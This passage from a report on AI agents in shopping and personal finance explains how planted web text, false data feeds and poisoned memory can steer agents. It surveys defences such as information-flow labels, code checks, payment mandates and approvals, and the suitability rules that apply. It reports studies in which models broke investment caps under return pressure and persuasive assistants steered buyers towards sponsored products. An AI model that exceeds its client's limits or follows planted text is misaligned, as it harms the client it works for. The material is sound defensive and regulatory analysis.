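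The benefit depended on how the shop ranked its products. When the shop also learned to maximise its income, it let sellers pay for higher positions, and consumer surplus fell by 37.1%. In a further test with fixed ranking rules, the sellers' tactics helped consumers as long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, but seriously harmed them when the ranking depended on payment alone. The shopping agent was a formula, not a language model, and the link between quality and profit margins was built into the simulation, so these results are more an illustration of an argument than a prediction about real shops.

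Affonso adds that a sales trick that works on one copy of an agent tends to work on all of them, which is a reason to be stricter with agents than with human shoppers. Persuasion techniques developed for people also work on models. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites a study of 126,000 conversations in which such techniques raised three leading models' rate of compliance with requests to 51.3%, from 35.3%.

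Banning sellers from using an agent's weaknesses would be difficult when they have done nothing dishonest. A contractor who answers first has only been prompt, so it makes more sense for the developer to have the agent wait for other offers. Supplier A might also argue in good faith that 13% is a sensible discount rate, which would be enough to win it the contract. If the company has already given its agent a 5% rate and a five-year contract life, the agent can report A's argument to the company and still compare the bids using the company's figures.

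## Technical defences, by where the check sits

Giving an agent the company's own discount rate of 5% helps only if the agent still uses 5% after reading a bidder's claim that 20% is standard. A developer can try to guard against such influence inside the model, in the software around it, or at the point where money leaves the account. The table lists the main defences in that order.

| Defence | What it examines | What it blocks | What still passes | Main cost |
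|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and warning prompts | The whole context | Many planted instructions | Persistent attackers, plausible false facts | Little |
| Separating untrusted data from actions | Where each piece of data came from | Planted instructions | False facts that the task needs | Fewer tasks finished without help |
| Protected client profile | Changes to the client's details | False claims about the client | False claims about investments | The client must make changes herself |
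| Code check on the decision | The proposed decision and independent data | Decisions outside the client's limits | Poor choices within the limits | Some good decisions blocked |
| Caps, delays and signed mandates | The order or payment | Oversized, altered or repeated payments | Valid payments for the wrong thing | Slower or narrower choices |
| Human approval | What the client sees on the screen | Choices she recognises as wrong | Choices that look normal | Her attention |

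### Training and warnings

Training a model to distrust planted text and adding warnings to its standing instructions take few resources, but neither guarantees protection. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which attackers always got past a combination of two such training methods, and got past 12 other defences about as easily. Self-checks failed against false facts in the stock-advice experiment, and a warning prompt did little against forged pages that cited one another.

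An agent may also break a limit that nobody has tampered with. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 economic decisions, each with a constraint such as a cap on one investment, a minimum wage or a duty to disclose fees. GLM-5 broke the constraint in 8.5% of its actions, the lowest rate, and Qwen2.5-7B in 40.6%, the highest. GPT-5.4 did so in 10.7%.

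All eight models refused when the user explicitly asked for a trade above the cap on investments. But when the user only set a return target, two models exceeded the cap in 92% and 94% of their trades, and two others did so in over 30%. A filter that looks for bad requests would have missed these trades because the user had not asked to exceed the cap.

Ling and colleagues also ran the agents for 30 rounds and raised the return target every ten. In the first ten rounds, every model kept to the cap. In the next ten, no permitted trade could reach the target, and on average 87.5% of trades broke the cap. GPT-5.4 broke it every time, though it had broken constraints in only 0.3% of the separate portfolio decisions. When the target stayed fixed, no model broke the cap.

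An outsider might be able to create the same pressure, though none took part in this experiment. A false report about house prices could make our client's $70,000 look too small and her target look too low. The models tested are older than the GPT-6 models that brokers offer, and newer ones may stick to limits better. A client who needs a limit to hold every time still has good reason to want it enforced outside the model.

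### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

The next defence restricts what a model can do if planted text fools it. Two well-known designs from 2025 are CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, and Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). CaMeL leaves the model unchanged and adds software that checks each use of a tool according to where the data came from (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

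Both designs divide the work between two models. A planner reads the client's request and decides which tools to use. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. A second, quarantined model can read the text and answer questions about it, but it has no tools. If a web page contains an instruction to send money, the only model that reads it has no tool for making the payment.

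FIDES enforces this with information-flow control, a technique from computer security that attaches a label to every piece of data and carries the label through each step. In the simplest version, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything made from both is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

Before a consequential action, such as a payment, ordinary code checks the labels. The developer can require the decision to pay and the payee to come from trusted data, but allow the payment to include a note from untrusted data. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every planted instruction in the AgentDojo benchmark.

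Agents protected this way finish fewer tasks by themselves. Kolluri and colleagues report a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they think the usual comparison is unfair. It compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that may do anything, whereas real products ask a person before consequential actions. They therefore counted the approvals each design would need. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the rules and can take them into account. These are their results with OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025.

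| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

### Why false facts still get through

Suppose our client asks her agent to compare five savings accounts and open the one with the highest rate. The planner writes the steps before seeing any of the pages. The quarantined model extracts one number from each page, and code picks the largest. If the third page contains an instruction to transfer her savings elsewhere, it has no effect, because the model returns only a number from that page. But if the page gives a rate of 5.1% when the account pays 3.9%, the model returns 5.1 and the agent opens the wrong account, even though every step has worked as designed.

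Costa and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of task helps explain this. A task is data-independent if one fixed series of actions completes it whatever the data says, as with forwarding the three latest emails. In a data-dependent task, the right action depends on what the agent finds. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on simulated websites, where the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post. It blocked every attack and needed no approvals, because none of those tasks depended on what strangers had written, whereas choosing an investment nearly always does.

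The developer could forbid untrusted data from influencing any purchase. That would stop the false rate, but it would also stop the agent from acting on its research, which is what the client wanted it to do. FIDES allows an exception for very short answers. The rules may let the quarantined model's answer affect an action if the model can only say yes or no, because a single bit is too small to carry an instruction. But a single bit can still steer a decision. If the question is whether a fund is safe for someone who needs her money in four years, a promoter only needs to get the model to answer "yes" when the fund is unsafe.

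Prudentia can instead prompt the client to endorse a piece of data, and her endorsement changes its label to trusted. She can sensibly endorse an email from her sister, but if she endorses a fund's fact sheet, she is vouching for figures she has no way to check.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, reach the same conclusion about CaMeL and similar defences and extend it to text that is accurate but one-sided. These defences also depend on correct labels. If a developer had marked the market-data tool in the stock-advice experiment as trusted, its reversed risk scores would have satisfied every rule.

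### A profile only the client can change

Labels can do more for facts about the client, because the rightful author is known. In FIDES, a label can list everyone who could have written a piece of data, and when the agent combines two pieces, the new label lists the possible writers of both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, says they track where values come from and which policies apply to those values. For a client profile, the policy could be that an entry may change the client's deadline, risk tolerance or spending limits only if no one but the client could have written it.

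| Entry | Possible writers | Can it change her limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline of four years, entered in a settings form | Client | Yes |
| "Now prefers growth", from the agent's summary of a session in which it read a fund's website | Client, fund's website | No |
| "Can wait six years", from an email the agent retrieved | Email's sender | No |

In an ordinary memory, the second entry would look like the agent's own knowledge of its client. Attaching the list of writers stops the entry from gaining trust as the agent copies it from one monthly summary to the next.

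The form has to be separate from the chat, because in the chat the agent would mistake a prefilled request or a pasted email for the client's own words. The agent could still notice in conversation that her plans seem to have changed and send her to the form.

This is stricter than it needs to be, because once the agent has read a single web page, everything it writes afterwards lists that page's author as a possible writer, even if the page had no effect. The client will sometimes mention a real change and nothing will happen until she fills in the form. That seems a minor inconvenience for details that change a few times in four years. Costa and colleagues tested their labels on email, messaging, travel and banking tasks, so it is unknown how well the labels would protect a client profile.

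### A check in ordinary code

Another program can examine the agent's decision before it takes effect. If the client's money is split between stocks and a riskless account, the volatility of the whole portfolio is:

σₚ = wσ

Suppose her profile limits the portfolio's volatility to 8%, and a steered agent proposes putting 80% in stocks. If the true volatility of stocks is 18%, the code computes 0.8 × 18% = 14.4% and rejects the plan. But if the code takes the volatility from the same false page the agent used, where it is listed as 9%, it computes 0.8 × 9% = 7.2% and lets the plan through.

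| Where the code gets the volatility | Figure used | Portfolio volatility | Result | Largest stock share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price history that the provider obtains itself | 18% | 14.4% | Fails | 44% |
| The attacker's page, by way of the agent | 9% | 7.2% | Passes | 89% |

The largest share allowed is the limit divided by the volatility figure, so halving the figure doubles that share. In a 30% fall, the plan that passed would lose $9,600 of the $40,000, while the largest share allowed under the true figure would lose about $5,300.

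The code must therefore use data that the agent can't influence. The agent should supply only the fund's official identifier and the amount. The code should look up the prices, fees and maturity dates through its own connection, and take the 8% limit from the protected profile. If the agent is also allowed to describe the fund, for example as "similar to a bond", false claims from a web page can reach the check through that description. A new fund with no price history should fail the check or go to the client.

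A check like this can work without identifying what misled the agent. In the earlier stock-share example, understating volatility, inflating the expected return and overstating the client's risk tolerance each raised the stock share from 39% to 77%. With the true volatility, 39% in stocks gives a portfolio volatility of 7.0%, which passes, and 77% gives 13.9%, which fails. The code therefore rejects the allocation produced by the inflated return, even though nobody can prove a forecast false.

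A limit on volatility won't catch a fund that is equally volatile but charges 1% a year more. Every property that matters to the client needs its own limit, and some limits measure the wrong thing. Wang and Saxena give an example from options trading. A trader sells a contract that obliges her to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the price falls, and buys a second contract that lets her sell them at $95. She collects $1 a share for the pair, so the most she can lose is $400. If misleading commentary persuades her agent to leave out the second contract as a waste of money, she could lose $9,900. A cap on order size wouldn't block this trade, because the order is no larger than before. The code would have to compute the largest possible loss and limit that.

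Few products do this. Wang and Saxena examined 26 AI systems for options trading, including the interfaces of eight brokers. Of the 22 that can place orders, ten enforce some limit outside the model before a trade, and four compute and enforce a maximum loss. None of the 26 verifies the sources of its text or compares its market data with an independent feed. These findings come from public code and documents, so a broker may have safeguards it doesn't describe. The two best-protected systems were hobby-scale projects with zero and three stars on GitHub. One checks risk before involving the model, which can only reject trades that have already passed.

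### The same check for time

Decisions about time can go through similar code.

| Rule | What the code compares | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cash floor | Money left in insured accounts, and the minimum in the profile | Moving the deposit into stocks |
| Locked horizon | The date an investment pays out, and the purchase date in the profile | Locking up money past the date she needs it |
| Fixed discount rate | Present values of the options, recomputed at the client's own rate | Choosing an option because of a false rate |
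| Delay | Time since the agent proposed an irreversible step | Acting on false urgency |

Suppose the client could still buy a house with a deposit of $65,000. Her monthly savings will supply $28,800 of it, so at least $36,200 of her $40,000 must stay in insured accounts, and no more than $3,800 can go into stocks. This cash floor needs no volatility figure, because she would have her $65,000 even if the stocks became worthless. In general, a rule that needs fewer outside facts gives an outsider less to falsify. The cash floor is much stricter than the 8% volatility limit, which would let her put about $17,800 into stocks. A 30% fall in those stocks would leave her with less than $63,500, so the cash floor is the better rule for her.

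The locked horizon needs one outside fact, the date the investment pays out. The code should get it from the issuer's official records, not from the page that recommended the bond. A fixed discount rate would let the code check the choice of supplier. At the company's own 5%, B is cheaper, so the code can stop an agent that has chosen A and ask for a reason. The code couldn't detect a false claim that B often delivers late unless the company kept its own delivery records.

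### Caps, delays and signed mandates

The outermost software controls apply when the order or payment leaves the agent. A spending cap limits the loss from one bad decision. A delay gives false news time to be corrected. The false report of explosions at the White House in 2013, for example, moved the market only briefly. Delay costs little when a decision isn't urgent. If the client is moving $40,000 from an account that pays 3% to one that pays 4%, waiting a week costs her less than $8. An agent that trades on news, however, can't wait a week. Delay also doesn't protect against a false fee that stays on a website for months, unless the software uses the time to check the figure against another source or notify the client.

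Payment companies are adding signed mandates, which are digital records of what the user authorised. The most developed system for this is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). According to The Paypers, Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, and its latest version supports payments that an agent makes while the user is away.

In AP2, a user who is present approves the final purchase, while a user who is absent approves a set of constraints in advance. According to Eco, a payments vendor, these can include allowed merchants and items, a budget, a range of amounts and dates, and rules on repeat purchases. The agent then assembles the purchase, and the merchant signs it. The agent adds its signature to a mandate containing a hash of the purchase, a short code that would change if anyone altered a detail. Before any money moves, the other parties check the signatures,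 the hash and the constraints.

This stops a merchant from raising the price after approval, a thief from using the same mandate twice and an agent from overspending. It does not protect the steps before the signature. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system because no complete public deployment existed. They conclude that a purchase with a valid signature may still not reflect what the user wanted, because an attacker can manipulate the catalogue data, tool results and messages that shape it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had found the same limit in the first version of AP2.

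The card networks' schemes also focus on authorisation. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to show that an agent did what the user asked "and nothing more" (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). Biometric Update reports that Mastercard also gives agents credentials with software-enforced spending limits. Visa relies on tokenisation, which replaces card numbers with restricted substitutes, and on data from across its network, according to PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale*.

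None of this distinguishes a good supplier from a bad one. If the company's mandate allows up to $200,000 for either A or B, a steered agent can choose A and produce flawless paperwork. A narrow mandate gives more protection. If a client authorises only three named funds, a promoter can steer her agent only among those three, but she has also done much of the choosing herself.

### What the client sees when she approves

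Approval works only if the client can recognise a bad recommendation. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Each of 2,012 regular e-book readers chose one book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B). Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of each participant's named books that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

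| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

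The labels had no significant effect on what people chose. Most participants failed to identify the sponsored books because they never suspected bias. With the openly persuasive assistant, only 22.3% reported any bias, but about 80% of the books those participants named were sponsored. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

The bias here came from the shop's own instructions, not from an outsider, and people would presumably take more care over $40,000 than over a free book. But few savers can tell whether a fund's stated risk is plausible, whereas readers know what they like to read. Savers would also have no sales pitch to notice, because an agent steered by a false figure presents the fund as the sensible result of its research.

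An approval screen is therefore more useful if it shows facts that the agent didn't write. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers send the approval request through a channel the agent doesn't control, tie it to the exact order and show the broker's own calculation of the largest possible loss. For the house deposit, the screen could also show the yearly fee in dollars and the date when she can get her money back. Some existing confirmations don't involve a person. The American broker tastytrade requires an agent to get a token from a trial run before it places an order. This can catch careless mistakes, but it doesn't prevent steering because the same agent can request the token and use it.

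### When asking the client pays

An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it or ask. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled this choice for a person who oversees several agents and isn't always available. Suppose an agent has asked its question, has no other work to do and is waiting for a reply. Another search of the records is worthwhile if:

q(η + w/a) > c

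Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, and c is its cost. A successful search saves the cost of the person's time, η, and the cost of waiting for them. Each period of delay costs w, and the person is available in a given period with probability a, so the expected wait is 1/a periods and costs w/a. If η and w are both 1 and a is 0.5, success saves 3, so a search that costs 0.1 is worth trying if its chance of success is above one in 30.

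An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for how questions delay one another cost 18% to 31% less on average than three simple rules for when to ask.

The model assumes that whatever the agent finds in the records is true. Steering breaks that assumption. If a fraction f of the answers found were planted, and acting on one cost L, the condition would become:

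q(η + w/a − fL) > c

With the numbers above, if 3% of the answers were planted and each cost 100, the expected loss would cancel the whole saving, and searching would never be worthwhile. A false deadline could cost our client thousands of dollars, while confirming the true one takes her a few seconds. Her agent should ask about her goals even when it has found an apparent answer. In the earlier test, asking about a changed risk answer prevented most of the mistaken changes. The agent shouldn't ask her about a fund's volatility, which she doesn't know either.

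The researchers also ran the policies with GPT-6.1 Sol agents that had to find a missing delivery requirement for a purchase. The agents recognised all 91 sets of documents that contained it and rejected all 276 that held only decoys, such as drafts and superseded versions. Current models can evidently handle untidy records well, but nobody had written these decoys to deceive them.

### Checks that block good decisions

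All of these restrictions will sometimes stop an agent from doing something useful. *Flowsh* (2026) tested a command-line environment for agents that tracks trusted and untrusted data. With no one available to approve exceptions, agents completed 18 of 18 task runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of 33 that involved untrusted data. Nearly all financial research involves untrusted data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds a limit to how much of the lost usefulness a better arrangement of agents can recover.

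That is a strong argument against applying such restrictions to everything an agent reads. It is weaker against a check on the final decision, which lets the agent read anything and intervenes only when its decision breaks the client's own limits. An 8% volatility limit would be far too strict for a 30-year-old's pension, so the limit has to come from her profile rather than one setting for all customers. When a decision fails the check, the system can also ask the client about it instead of refusing it. Anyone selling a filter for false news should say how much true news it rejects. Wang and Saxena propose comparing such defences at the same rate of false alarms.

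A mistaken block could do real harm in a market crisis. If the volatility of stocks rose from 18% to 30%, the volatility of a portfolio with 39% in stocks would rise from 7.0% to 11.7%, and the client would break her limit without having done anything. If the code then sold her shares, it would sell while prices were falling and everyone else was selling, as the automatic loss limits did in the market simulation. The code should instead refuse new purchases and let her decide what to do with the shares she already holds.

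### Approvals that become a formality

People who face constant requests for approval stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and it is a good reason not to send every decision to the client. She would have 48 monthly reviews to approve before buying her house, nearly all of them routine. By the second year she would probably tap "yes" without looking, and an attacker who waited until then could get a harmful decision approved.

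Checks in code can reduce the number of approval requests a person receives, so the remaining ones stand out. In *Flowsh*'s tests with planted instructions, the person received an average of 1.2 requests, including the one whose refusal blocked the attack, compared with 4.1 and 3.5 in two looser environments. In 39 of the 45 runs in which the planted text reached the model, the first request the person saw was the attack.

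Asking users to approve data instead of actions further reduces the number of approvals. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks, which the user can endorse once instead of approving ten separate actions. This works against planted instructions, which the user may well spot in an email. It is a poor defence against steering, because one careless endorsement of a fund's fact sheet would cover every later purchase based on it.

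For the house deposit, the agent could invest each month's $600 without asking, as long as the purchase passed the code's check against her limits. It would need her approval to change her profile, buy a new kind of product, lock up money or exceed a limit, so she might be asked a handful of times in four years. Nobody would review the routine purchases, so an expensive fund that broke no rule could stay in her plan until she bought the house. The code would therefore need to include the limit on fees from the start.

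## What suitability rules require of automated advice

A volatility limit or a purchase date can restrain a steered agent only if someone is required to apply it. The law already imposes a similar duty on firms that give regulated advice. A firm that recommends or chooses investments for an individual must have good grounds to believe they suit her, even if software made the choice. These rules may not cover an agent that the client connects to her brokerage account herself.

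### American rules

In the United States, an investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in their best interests. The adviser may therefore give only suitable advice, based on a reasonable judgement about the client's finances and goals. In February 2017, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published guidance on how robo-advisers could meet this duty. The full text is in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a collection of documents on digital advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis.

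The staff had found that some robo-advisers relied entirely on an online questionnaire. Some gave clients no room to explain an answer, and some had no way to ask a follow-up question. The guidance suggests alerting a client whose answers contradict each other, or flagging the contradiction for the firm to follow up. It also suggests testing the code before launch and periodically afterwards, supervising outside companies that write or manage it, and preparing for cyberattacks.

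These are suggestions about what a firm "may wish to consider". The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) carry a notice that staff statements have no legal force. However, the fiduciary duty is binding, and so is a separate rule that requires every registered adviser to have written compliance policies and review them each year.

Brokers have had to follow Regulation Best Interest since June 2020 when they make recommendations to individuals. A broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs of what it recommends, and have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest given her profile, which includes her finances, goals, risk tolerance, time horizon and need for ready cash. The broker also can't put its own interests ahead of hers.

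The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, has an older suitability rule, Rule 2111. It requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommended investment suits at least some investors and this customer in particular. A series of recommended trades must also not be excessive as a whole, even if the broker doesn't control the account. The rule no longer applies to recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, so it now matters mainly for customers that regulation doesn't cover, such as a company investing its spare cash.

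It isn't always obvious when a conversation becomes advice. Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Between the Lines* that a chat can begin with a question about what a type of fund is and gradually become a personal recommendation.

In 2023, the SEC proposed an additional rule on predictive data analytics, meaning technology that guides investors' behaviour. The rule would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate any conflict of interest that led such technology to put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would have done little to prevent steering by outsiders, because it covered only conflicts between firms and investors, and an outsider who falsifies a fund's risk is serving his own interests.

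### European and British rules

Article 25 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, requires a firm that gives advice or manages a portfolio to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances and goals. The firm's recommendations must fit both the client's risk tolerance and their ability to bear losses, so an agent that considers only risk tolerance does not fully apply the test.

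Articles 54 and 55 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 also require the firm to ask how long the client wants to hold the investment. The firm must take reasonable steps to ensure that the client's information is reliable, such as looking for obvious inaccuracies, and it must understand the costs and risks of the products it selects. It must not recommend a product if none is suitable. An adviser must explain in writing how a recommendation fits the client's goals, time horizon and capacity for loss. Firms that offer periodic assessments must repeat them at least once a year.

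Two provisions matter especially for AI agents. Article 54 keeps a firm fully responsible for suitability when it uses an automated system. Article 55 lets the firm rely on what a client has told it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete.

Under the European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) guidelines on applying these rules, firms should avoid relying too much on clients' self-assessments and should keep the information they use to classify products accurate and up to date. A robo-adviser should also document and test its algorithm, control changes to it and prevent unauthorised access.

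ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes closest to addressing planted information. ESMA asks firms to have strong controls on "the accuracy of information supplied to and/or utilised by AI systems" before they give any advice. That wording covers market-data feeds and web pages as well as training data. ESMA also expects frequent checks afterwards, tests under extreme market conditions, and records of the data sources, algorithms and changes. The statement is initial guidance, and firms can scale their testing to the risks.

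In the United Kingdom, the suitability rules are in two chapters of the Financial Conduct Authority's Conduct of Business Sourcebook (COBS). COBS 9A, which derives from the EU rules, covers most advice on shares and funds, while COBS 9 covers other business, such as advice on personal pensions. Since 2023, the Consumer Duty has also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and help them pursue their financial objectives. Because experiments on tampered data are now public, a firm would struggle to argue that such tampering was unforeseeable.

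### Regulators' statements on agents in late 2026

Britain's FCA says it plans no extra regulations for AI and will rely on existing frameworks. Its page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the AI. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, in real time and under stress. The regulator also wants clear limits on agents, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

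FINRA published its oversight report for 2027 on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. A firm that followed this advice could let its agent propose a portfolio but would need a separate system to place the orders, and that system could check them first.

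The SEC set out its own priorities in October. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that examiners will check whether a product's volatility, liquidity, costs and time horizon fit the client's profile. That comparison does not depend on how the agent chose the product. Examiners will also look at how brokers weigh costs and consider reasonable alternatives, which could help expose an agent steered towards an expensive fund.

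The SEC's work on outside attackers concerns threats other than altered data feeds. *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) describes a shift in focus from what firms claim about their AI to how they protect themselves against AI-enabled attacks, such as phishing and deepfake calls. A phishing email is meant to trick a person, while an altered feed can mislead an agent without anyone at the firm seeing a suspicious message. The previous year's priorities did mention the risks of alternative sources of data (Goodwin, 2025).

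Firms may not be ready for such checks. Shaw (2026) reports in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI or on how their vendors should handle cybersecurity.

### What each duty would catch

The three sets of rules differ in wording and force, but together they contain seven relevant duties. The table shows how each one fares against four kinds of tampering. A false deadline means someone has changed the date given for when the client needs her money.

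| Duty | Changed client profile | False product risk score | Poisoned memory | False deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect information on the client | Yes, if the agent uses the client's own form | No | Yes, if the form overrides memory | Yes, if the date comes from the form |
| Test it for consistency | If the change contradicts other answers | No | Rarely | If it contradicts her stated plans |
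| Know the product | No | Yes, with an independent source | Only false claims about products | No |
| Match the product to the client | No | Only if the product fails another test | No | No |
| Keep records | Afterwards, if old versions survive | Afterwards, if the figure survives | Afterwards, if the entry and its source survive | Afterwards, if old versions survive |
| Test the algorithm | Only with false profiles | Only with false scores | Only with false memories | Only with false dates |
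| Review over time | If the client confirms her details | If the firm uses independent data | If the client sees the stored entry | If the client confirms the date |

Collecting a client's information helps only if the agent keeps using it. A firm may have a complete questionnaire on file while its agent works from a later memory entry that reads "now prefers growth". The firm's records would show that it met its duty, but its advice would no longer be based on the client's answers. The protected client profile described in the previous section would prevent this.

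Consistency tests work best against careless tampering. If someone changes the client's attitude to risk from cautious to adventurous, but her profile still shows that she plans to buy a house in four years and has no other savings, software could flag the mismatch. If someone only moves the purchase from four years away to six, the change contradicts nothing else in her profile. The new date wouldn't be "manifestly" wrong under Article 55 either, so a European firm might be entitled to rely on it if it appeared to come from her.

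Asking her would settle the matter, as it mostly did in Bakshi and colleagues' scripted test. The American guidance recommends much the same for contradictory answers, although it was meant for clients who had misread a question.

The duty to know the product is the only one aimed directly at false facts about investments. The rules don't specify how many sources a firm must consult. A firm that computed a fund's volatility from its price history would catch a false figure, but a firm that bought data from a reputable vendor might argue that it had taken reasonable care. That argument is harder to make since ESMA's 2024 statement, in which the regulator asks firms to source third-party data carefully too.

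Tests of the algorithm can miss bad advice caused by tampered data. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied a sensible risk limit to false scores. A test with true data would show that the limit worked, and a simulated market crash would show how it coped with falling prices, but neither would show what happened when Amazon appeared to be one of the safest stocks on the list. To catch this, the firm would have to run the same client through the agent twice, once with true data and once with tampered data. ESMA asks firms to manage "data security vulnerabilities", which could be read to include such a test, but its statement doesn't describe one.

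If an agent reconsiders the plan every month but the firm reviews it only once a year, a false preference that enters the agent's memory just after one review could affect a dozen decisions before the next. The review would catch it only if the firm read the preference back to the client. Asking whether "anything has changed" wouldn't be enough, because as far as she knows, nothing has.

### A cautious client in 80% stocks

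Suppose our client uses a regulated robo-adviser whose AI agent manages her portfolio. She has told the firm that she is cautious, needs the money in four years and has no other savings. The firm limits the volatility of cautious clients' portfolios to 8%.

Someone then alters the firm's data feed to list the volatility of stock funds as 9% instead of 18%. The agent puts $32,000 of her $40,000 into stocks, and the firm's software approves the order.

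Besides this calculation, the firm had to consider whether she could afford a loss and when she would need the money.

| What the firm must judge | What it could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the risk fits her tolerance | Volatility from the altered feed | Passes, at 7.2% |
| Whether she could afford the loss | An assumed 30% fall in stocks | Fails, because she would lose $9,600 |
| Whether it fits her time horizon | The purchase date on her form | Fails, because four years is too short for 80% in stocks |

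After such a fall, her remaining savings and monthly contributions would total $59,200, which is $10,800 short of the $70,000 she needs. The second and third tests don't use the feed, so a firm that applied them would have stopped the order even without knowing about the attack.

A firm may wrongly treat a single risk score as enough to establish suitability. Ross and Lo argue that advice that depends on one dominant input fails the legal suitability standard, however well it is explained. Most of the models they tested relied heavily on stated risk tolerance. An agent that does the same would need the other two tests to run in separate code.

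If the order goes through, the firm's later duties give it several chances to find the mistake.

| When | What happens | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Around the time of the purchase | The client receives an explanation of the portfolio | 80% in stocks, with the false volatility as a reason |
| At the next monthly check, if the vendor has corrected the feed | The software computes a volatility of 14.4% | A clear breach of her 8% limit |
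| After three months | An EU portfolio manager sends a statement | Her holdings, but not why the agent chose them |
| After a year | The firm repeats the suitability assessment | Nothing new, if the feed is still false |
| When the portfolio has fallen by 10% | An EU portfolio manager must notify her | A $4,000 loss, but not its cause |
| After a complaint or during an examination | Someone compares the firm's records with past prices | The false figure, if the firm kept it |

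A brief attack could therefore be detected sooner than a lasting one. If the vendor corrects the feed after two weeks, the agent's own monthly check will reveal the problem, but the portfolio will keep passing as long as the checks use the false figure.

The notice of a 10% loss doesn't depend on the false volatility. But with 80% of her money in stocks, she would get the notice only after stocks fell about 12.5%, assuming the rest of her savings held its value. If the market rises for four years instead, she may buy her house without learning that the portfolio was unsuitable.

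Whether anyone can find the cause depends on how good the records are. A record that names only the data vendor meets ESMA's request for "data sources", but it won't help if the vendor has since corrected the figure. The firm would have to keep the 9% itself, the time it arrived and the version of the client profile in use. An examiner could then compare the figure with past prices and quickly find the discrepancy, rather than seeing only an unsuitable portfolio and perhaps blaming the model. American advisers must generally keep their required records for five years, which is longer than this plan lasts, but many firms wouldn't think to keep a record of every figure an agent read.

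None of this proves that the firm broke the law. Under American rules, the firm needed a reasonable basis for its recommendation, and the SEC judges a broker's recommendation by what was known at the time, not by how the investment later performed. If the firm had checked the volatility against a second source, and an attacker had falsified both, it might have met its duty even though the client ended up with the wrong portfolio. But here the client's form alone gave the firm enough reason to refuse.

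### What the enforcement cases were about

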